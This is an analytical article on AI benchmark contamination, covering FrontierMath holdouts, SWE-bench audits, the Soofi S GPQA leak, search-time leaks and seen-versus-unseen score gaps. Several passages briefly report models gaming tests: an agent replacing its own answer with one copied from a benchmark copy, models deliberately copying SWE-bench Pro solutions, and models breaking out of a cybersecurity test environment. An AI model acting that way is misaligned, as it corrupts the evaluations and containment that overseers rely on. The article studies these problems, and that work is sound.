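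A large gap can appear even on a public test, as it did on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible reason. A model trained that way might be weaker on skills that those outputs rarely demonstrate.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of closed models. GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI in April, scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, only 9 points more than Kimi K3. CAISI and UK AISI did not compare Kimi K3's results on public and private versions of the same task, so their assessment provides little evidence about contamination.

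### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Comparing two parts of one benchmark avoids most of these differences in subject and format. FrontierMath allows such a comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems, and has the statements and solutions for all but a holdout of 50.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the text of all 290 unpublished problems in the main part of the benchmark, Tiers 1–3, but solutions to only 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the harder Tier 4, with solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the material it held, its models should do better on those problems. The GPT-5.2 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

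| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Problems with solutions held by OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Only the result for Tiers 1–3 points towards contamination, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. With about 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points or hide a real one. On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. Those problems may be easier, which would hide a moderate benefit from exposure to the others. A holdout is a more useful check if it is large and its makers assign problems to it at random.

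### Private benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark can also stop being useful because the best models all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measured it on 60 benchmarks. They take the scores of the five best models, divide the difference between the best and the fifth by its standard error to get *R*, and compute

saturation = exp(−*R*²).

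The index is 1 if the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. The standard error uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that huge benchmarks do not dominate. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%, the index is 0.47 on a test of 10,000 items. On a test of 400 items, it is 0.86, which counts as high.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less saturated, though the effect of size comes partly from the index's formula. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

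That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a very weak comparison, because only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Saturation is also different from inflation. If five models score 95% on a public test they have memorised, and five score 95% on a private test they can solve, both tests are equally saturated. The study is therefore evidence about how long a benchmark can rank the best models, but it does not show whether keeping a benchmark private keeps its scores accurate.

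FrontierMath's Tier 4 shows how quickly models can reach the maximum score on a private test. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch's data, lists a top score of 100% on the current private version, from an OpenAI model that Epoch tested in September 2026. OpenAI has access to some of the problems, but the model also solved any that OpenAI has not seen, so that access cannot fully explain the score.

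### Secrecy, trust and errors

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules secret while publishing its design. The design states what the test should measure and includes evidence that it does so. They use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as their example. Its makers keep current questions confidential but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

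When an evaluator tests a closed model through its developer's service, the developer receives every question and can store it. CAISI tested the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. A private test may therefore be better protected from the developers of open models than from those of closed ones.

Who holds the test items also matters. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that both runs benchmarks and sells services to model developers could favour its clients. OpenAI had a more direct conflict of interest, since it held most of the problems in a test that compared its models with competitors' models. CAISI sells nothing, but it is a US agency that compares American models with Chinese ones, so readers have reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

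Keeping a test private also makes its errors harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found them, because only 12 problems were public. A benchmark with a public half and a secret half, such as MMLU-CF, lets outsiders check the public questions for mistakes.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. When a model reads a question, it stores numbers for each token, called the key-value cache, which it uses to write its answer. Benchmark makers would publish this cache, the model's internal state at the last token, and the correct answer in plain text. A model could answer from the cache and internal state, but ordinary training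 needs the question's tokens, which would not be published.

Each model has its own internal format, so evaluators would have to translate the numbers from one reference model to every other. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is possible, but an inaccurate translation would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. If a model can answer a question from the stored numbers, someone could presumably recover the text by adding an instruction to repeat the question. If the text were unrecoverable, outsiders would be no better able to find faulty questions than they are with a private test.

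## Documented cases of contaminated benchmarks

Developers and outsiders sometimes trace how test material reached a model and publish the details. They also tend to find faults in the benchmark that can raise or lower scores without any contamination. SWE-bench Verified, the public software benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.6, had both problems.

### SWE-bench Verified

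SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before the fix. It has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidates from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

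OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description did not specify, so correct fixes could fail. One test, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

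The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI picked out. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points. The slow progress is therefore poor evidence that models had stopped improving at software work.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly noted that Django, a web framework, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary name but can recall one it has seen, so passing a faulty test can be evidence that it has seen the later code or release notes. If such exposure explains all 31 successes, it added about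 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, and it may also have helped on tasks without faulty tests.

OpenAI also tested for exposure directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 had the official fix in front of it, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for hints that GPT-5 had given away. All three models recalled some tasks:

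- From a fragment of a description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to Django's login code.
- Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code that the fix removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the description and the changed line of code, with the right line numbers.

These examples are convincing for the tasks concerned, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks the models recalled. It is also unclear where the models had seen the material. The lines Opus 4.5 quoted were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and the line GPT-5.2 produced was added to Django's public code with the fix. A model trained on the two projects' code could have learned these lines without seeing the benchmark. Deleting the benchmark's files from the training data would not prevent this.

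### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall there. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

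Overly strict tests lower scores, as do descriptions that omit requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. Tests that check too little raise them, because they accept incomplete fixes. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

The top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, because its pass rate of 80.3% amounts to 587 tasks and the agents counted only 531 as sound. Weak tests, good guesses or exposure to the tasks in training could account for this, but the audit did not try to distinguish between these causes.

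A low score can also come from the evaluation software. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that their model, Soofi S, at first scored 9.8% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The software cut off each solution at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before the model reached an answer. When the software allowed blank lines and up to 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 79.4%.

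### GPQA Diamond in the training data of Soofi S

Soofi S is an open model with about 32 billion parameters, which a consortium of German research institutes and companies released in July 2026. Its training data included a dataset called QA-base, which was meant to contain reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. The developers deliberately trained the model on the test task and described this openly.

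GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, contains only test questions, stored in a single file that the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The program that assembled QA-base selected files by label, so it included the test questions. As a result, Soofi S trained on paraphrases of GPQA questions, including those in the 198-question Diamond set, and on German machine translations of them.

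Shortly after the release, outsiders found the GPQA questions in the published dataset. Droste and colleagues confirmed the error and found that it also affected three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, but they had not used those three to evaluate the model. They removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared, and released a corrected dataset. They also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests because it included GPQA.

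The developers had tracked benchmark scores during training and seen nothing unusual. In the phase that included QA-base, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Because the model was improving in general and nobody trained a clean copy for comparison, the 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond does not show how much contamination inflated the score.

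A comparison with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S, gives a better indication of the inflation. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally beat it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU's science part, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the harder half of ARC, the two models were within about a point of each other. Much of the lead on GPQA Diamond was therefore probably inflation, although the benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance alone can produce a difference of several points.

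Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, took the incident as evidence that openness works, since outsiders could find the error only because the data were public. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data could also be found only because those data were public. The consortium also replied that the affected data were a tiny part of the total, and that a member company, ellamind, had confirmed the model's results on unpublished questions.

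QA-base's small share of its training phase, about 0.05%, is not very reassuring, because it still amounts to more than 3 billion tokens, enough to hold many versions of 198 questions. QA-base also came late in training, so little training followed that could dilute its effect.

The developers now check each dataset against a list of approved training files, which would have stopped this leak. They also screen the data for word sequences that also appear in their tests. This second check would probably have missed many of the paraphrases, though an embedding search might have found them.

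### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

When training data are closed, outsiders mostly depend on the developer to report a leak. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor discloses that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's coding benchmark.

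Cursor says the exact impact is unclear. It left CursorBench out of the results in that announcement, but another Cursor page includes a CursorBench result for Grok 4.5. The company has removed the snapshot from the data for future models and is preparing a larger update to the benchmark.

The footnote does not specify whether the snapshot contained solutions to the benchmark's tasks or only related code. Related code could also help a model, as knowledge of Django does on SWE-bench Verified, and keeping the tasks secret would not remove that advantage.

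### Answers found during the test

Leaks can also happen during the test, when a model with web access finds the answers online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened to three search agents from the company Perplexity in May and June 2025. It counted a question as contaminated if the agent's search returned a copy of it from Hugging Face.

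This happened for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found a different one in a copy of the benchmark and submitted that instead.

Agents did better on the contaminated questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, contamination raised the score on the whole benchmark by about half a point, since 3.4% of the questions were contaminated. On GPQA, finding a copy made little difference overall because the agents could answer most of the questions without searching.

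The 3.4% is probably an undercount, since it covers a single website. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before a benchmark's release. Later copies and discussions of the questions may have raised the unrestricted scores, but newer pages can also contain legitimate information, and the date filter was imperfect. The 3.4% rate does not apply to other agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

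More recent figures come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require extensive web searching. In March 2026, Anthropic used an improved detection method to recheck for answers that its models had reached by unintended routes. The corrections appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did with them |
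|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked them wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran them; 8 were still right |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked them wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran them; 5 were still right |

Marking a flagged answer wrong can overcorrect, because the model might have found the answer legitimately. Marking all 11 of Opus 4.6's flagged answers wrong in the multi-agent version would have lowered the score by 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The corrections are small partly because Anthropic had already screened the results. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of websites, had a model read every transcript, and checked the suspicious ones by hand. The improved method still found three more cases, which lowered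 the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-bench Pro benchmark because some models had deliberately copied existing solutions to its tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Angulo and colleagues point out that contamination during a test is specific to each run. A benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance, because it depends on which tools the evaluator allows and how the model uses them. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators isolate the test, review the transcripts and report these precautions with the score. However, isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when models broke out of the environment for a cybersecurity test.

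### How common such cases are

Case reports show that contamination happens and how, but not how common it is across benchmarks. The GPQA leak was found because the training data were public, and the CursorBench leak is known because the company disclosed it. A developer with closed data could make the same labelling mistake as the Soofi team and never notice, since the scores did not reveal it. But the reports may also make contamination look more common than it is, because people rarely write about clean benchmarks.

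Reports of leaks during tests mostly involve agents, partly because only agents leave a record of what they looked up, according to Angulo and colleagues. They audited 41 documents, including evaluation papers and documents released by seven organisations, and found none that addressed all five types of contamination in their scheme. Developers that suspect contamination may not be able to measure its effect. Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's score of 99.8% on AIME 2025 but does not estimate by how much.

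## Explanations for a gap that closes with scale

The strongest models often score about the same on tests they may have seen and on new ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.2 points lower on the newly written GSM1k than on GSM8K, while several smaller models scored 6 to 8 points lower. Better generalisation could explain why the scores converge, but so could at least three other factors.

| Explanation | Why the scores converge | What else it predicts |
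|---|---|---|
| Broader ability | The model can solve new items, so having seen an item adds little | The gap stays small on harder items and on unfamiliar kinds of task |
| Score ceiling | Both scores are close to 100%, which leaves no room for a gap | The gap returns on harder items |
| The "unseen" test was also seen or practised | Training raised both scores | Both scores fall on a kind of task that training did not cover |
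| Dilution | Later training on other text erased the effect of exposure | The gap returns if exposure comes late in training |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. Earlier experiments deliberately produced two of the effects. OLMo-7B forgot copied test questions through dilution, and Olmo 3 showed almost no gap on MuSR because training on one half of the benchmark also raised its score on the other half.

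Checking which score moved helps distinguish broader ability, which raises the unseen score, from dilution, which lowers the seen score. Comparing released models by size cannot cleanly separate these effects, because larger models often also train on more text and receive more training for common benchmarks.

### The arithmetic of a ceiling

Suppose a model gets 60% of seen questions right and 50% of unseen ones. Its odds of success are 1.5 (60 to 40) on the seen questions and 1 (50 to 50) on the unseen ones, so the odds ratio, a common measure of relative advantage, is 1.5.

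Suppose a larger model gets 95% of the unseen questions right, which gives odds of 19. With the same odds ratio, its odds on seen questions are 28.5, and its score is 28.5 / 29.5, or 96.6%. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 1.6, even though the odds ratio hasn't changed. The last column shows roughly how many questions each of the two tests would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

| Unseen score | Seen score with an odds ratio of 1.5 | Gap | Questions needed per test |
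|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 380 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 points | 680 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points | 1,300 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points | 2,400 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points | 12,000 |

Exposure might not keep the odds ratio constant. If it instead gave the model the answers to a random fifth of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, the gap would fall from 10 points to 1 as accuracy on unseen questions rose from 50% to 95%. Under either assumption, the gap in percentage points shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the model benefits from exposure as much as before.

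With the usual prompt, Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Phi-3 Medium only 4.4 points lower. But their odds ratios were about 1.3 and 1.4, so the stronger model's relative advantage on GSM8K was, if anything, larger. With an odds ratio of 1.4, GPT-4o would have had a gap of about 1.9 points, which chance could easily hide on tests of that size, so its actual gap of 0.2 points does not rule out a similar advantage.

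A stricter scoring rule can reveal differences between scores near the ceiling. If a model must answer four similar questions correctly in a row, and its errors are independent, success rates of 95% and 96.6% become 81% and 87%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied such a rule to 544 simple prompts grouped into families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Occasional errors would explain most of this drop, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time. But the stricter rule also widened the range of the five models' scores, which ran from 80.5% to 92.4%.

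### Common and rare versions of a task

The ceiling explanation predicts that a gap will return on harder questions, and researchers have tested this with common and rare versions of the same task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, argue that training models to predict internet text affects how they do other tasks. One of their tasks uses a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, although both are equally hard to decode.

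GPT-4 did worse on rare versions of several tasks. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare form. It was also less accurate when the correct answer was improbable text, decoding 51% of ciphers when the answer was a likely sentence but 13% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues claim that the rare cases are harder for language models, not that models cannot do them.

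*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason. The model did far better than earlier models on the rare versions, and about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. For example, it was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, and 99.9% accurate when using the second letters.

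Because these scores were so high, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave the model lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters to sort them. On these lists, it did substantially better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order. On the ciphers, it did equally well with both shifts when the answer was a likely sentence, but better with the common shift when the answer was less likely. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the rare version of the acronym task, though its accuracy was almost the same on both versions.

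The equal scores were therefore partly a ceiling effect, but they also reflected broader ability, since the model had improved at the rare versions. Training frequency is not the same as exposure to particular test items, but the experiment shows that a model's ability can still differ between two kinds of task when its scores on them are equal.

The model is more than two years old, and many such weaknesses have since faded. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classify 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that the fitted effect has fallen to a fifth or less of its original size, and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings include difficulty with arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, which GPT-4 showed in 2023. The weakened ones include the reversal curse, in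 which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A".

Queen and Zou ran the same set-ups as the original studies. That is the right way to check whether a finding still holds, but it tells us less about why an effect has faded. If newer models solve almost every sum in the old test, only longer sums can show whether an unfamiliar number base still puts them at a disadvantage.

### Tracing answers to training data

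Researchers can also ask which training documents a model's answer depended on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. They then estimated the influence of each document *x* on each answer as

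influence = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

Here *L*(*x*) is the model's loss on the document, and *f* is the log probability that the model gives to its answer. The symbol ∇ shows how each changes as the model's weights change, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. Influence is positive if learning the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. The formula approximates the effect of counting the document slightly more in training, which researchers could otherwise measure only by retraining the model. Even so, ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 5 million documents.

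For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Less influential documents in the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

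The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed the method instead. For every slope question, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or a formula for calculating a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others.

These results suggest that the models were not retrieving solutions. But code that calculates slopes is also practice for slope questions, so the results could reflect practice on that kind of question just as well as broad ability. Documents that helped with one kind of mathematical question mostly did not help with another. The sample may also have missed rare documents that mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues give reasons to think this unlikely. They did not examine the fine-tuning data. They also state that their results do not mean that contamination is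 harmless.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared models' probabilities with the frequencies of phrases in the training data. They first paired phrases from test questions with related phrases from the answers, such as an English expression and its German translation. For each pair, they computed

(times the two phrases occur in the same document) / (times the question phrase occurs).

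If the English expression occurs 200 times and the German one appears with it 50 times, the result is 0.25. They then ranked the pairs twice, once by this number and once by the probability the model gave to the answer phrase. They call the correlation between the two rankings distributional memorisation, and treat a lower correlation as more generalisation.

In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this correlation rose with size on TriviaQA but fell on MMLU. It was not significant on translation or GSM8K. If stronger models follow the same pattern, scale should narrow the seen-unseen gap more on reasoning tests than on trivia, where a model usually cannot work out the answer.

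However, a low correlation is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model that writes nonsense also produces text unlike its training data. The GSM8K result is particularly hard to interpret because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Wang and colleagues checked the training data for copied test questions only by matching runs of 8 and 14 words, which would miss paraphrases.

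*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the training data instead of analysing it. Models trained on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and this first stage improved the later training. Because abstract data contain little subject matter, leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the improvement, so the result supports the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts.

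*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical research, reports that memorisation of training text increases with model size, so a closing gap does not mean that larger models memorise less. The survey also describes evidence that models can piece together a memory of a text from several near-copies. A larger model may therefore remember more of a benchmark than a smaller one but need that memory less.

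### Questions with the wrong answer key

A benchmark question with a wrong answer key can help separate recall from reasoning, because the two should lead to different answers. One MMLU question asks for a biotic factor (one involving living things) that could affect a population's growth. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but the right answer is a sudden reduction in the animals available as food. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports that the tested model rejected this key, which a model relying on memory of the key would have accepted.

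Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder found many more such cases in a study released on 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer matched the researchers' judgment on 61 of the 63.

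EconoTimes does not report any conclusion by Yue and Vance about memorisation, so this is an inference from their results. If the models had been repeating MMLU's key from memory, they would have given its wrong answers. None of them did on these 63 questions, so recall of the key did not determine their answers. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected 34 of the errors, and the models could have learned those corrections, so the 29 newly discovered errors are better evidence.

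The inference does not extend to the rest of MMLU. Yue and Vance found these questions by looking for unanimous disagreement with the answer key, which excludes any question on which even one model gave the key's wrong answer. Of 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had corrected, 51 did not produce unanimous disagreement. Counting how often each model gave the key's wrong answer across all known errors would be a fairer test of recall. A model could also have seen the right answer elsewhere, for example in the exam the question came from.

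Agreement between models would not have been enough to show that the answer keys were wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when their answers were paired at random. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% on a much harder one.

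*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar audit of medical questions. On 94 questions, at least eight of 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 and a second reviewer rejected the key on 59 of these. This is weaker support than Yue and Vance's because the audit relied on language models, which may share the tested models' errors.

Wrong keys also limit the score of a model that always answers correctly. At least 114 of the 5,406 questions have wrong keys, so such a model would score at most about 97.9%. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the key. When models score near the limit, wrong keys can also change their ranking. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on one benchmark after a revision.

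Models are less able to depart from their training data when they cannot work out the answer. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions about legal and technical texts whose publishers had later corrected an error. Five models answered without access to the documents. Of the 127 answers that matched either the original or the corrected text, 57 matched the original error. One question was whether EU law requires a certain test for plastics that touch food, which cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. This fits the difference Ruis and colleagues found between factual and mathematical questions.

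### Problems with no known answer

An unsolved problem is the strictest kind of held-out item, because the training data cannot contain a solution that nobody has found. In October 2026, OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of the approximately 4,000 mathematics problems it tried, or roughly 9%. Memorized solutions cannot explain these results, except where an overlooked paper already contained one. A score ceiling cannot explain them either, because a 9% success rate is far below the maximum. Broader ability must therefore be part of the reason that strong models do well on new questions, at least in mathematics.

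The 9% is not comparable to a benchmark score, because it combines full solutions with partial progress and the problems were not a random sample. It also doesn't measure the gap between seen and unseen problems. That would require equally hard problems whose solutions the model had seen, and nobody knows how hard an open problem is before someone solves it. Although the problems are new, models practise proving theorems extensively in training.

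In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, which had been among the most important open problems in group theory. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) called these results extraordinarily impressive. But he doubted that models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models are so fast that they would then have produced a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI reported progress on 372 problems, which looked much more like a flood. But the model made no reported progress on the other nine-tenths of the problems, so its ability may still be uneven.

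Success in mathematics may also transfer poorly to other work. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best case for AI agents, because a theorem's statement already specifies exactly what counts as success and a program can check the proof. In most other fields, someone must first write such a specification, which can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer also believes that models generalise well only to tasks close to those they trained on, but the evidence offered is thin. It includes the fact that software firms still hire weak engineers, which could have many other causes. The point about specifications is stronger, because it explains why developers can train and test models more easily on proofs than on open-ended tasks.

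An open-ended task, such as planning a research programme or advising a client, may have many acceptable answers, and its goal may be unclear at the start. A model can find a proof after many failed attempts if a checker rejects the failures, but it has no such checker when choosing between two plausible plans. Strength in one area also does not guarantee strength in another. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested still made mistakes on simple prompts, and 73% of their wrong answers involved visual perception, in tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.
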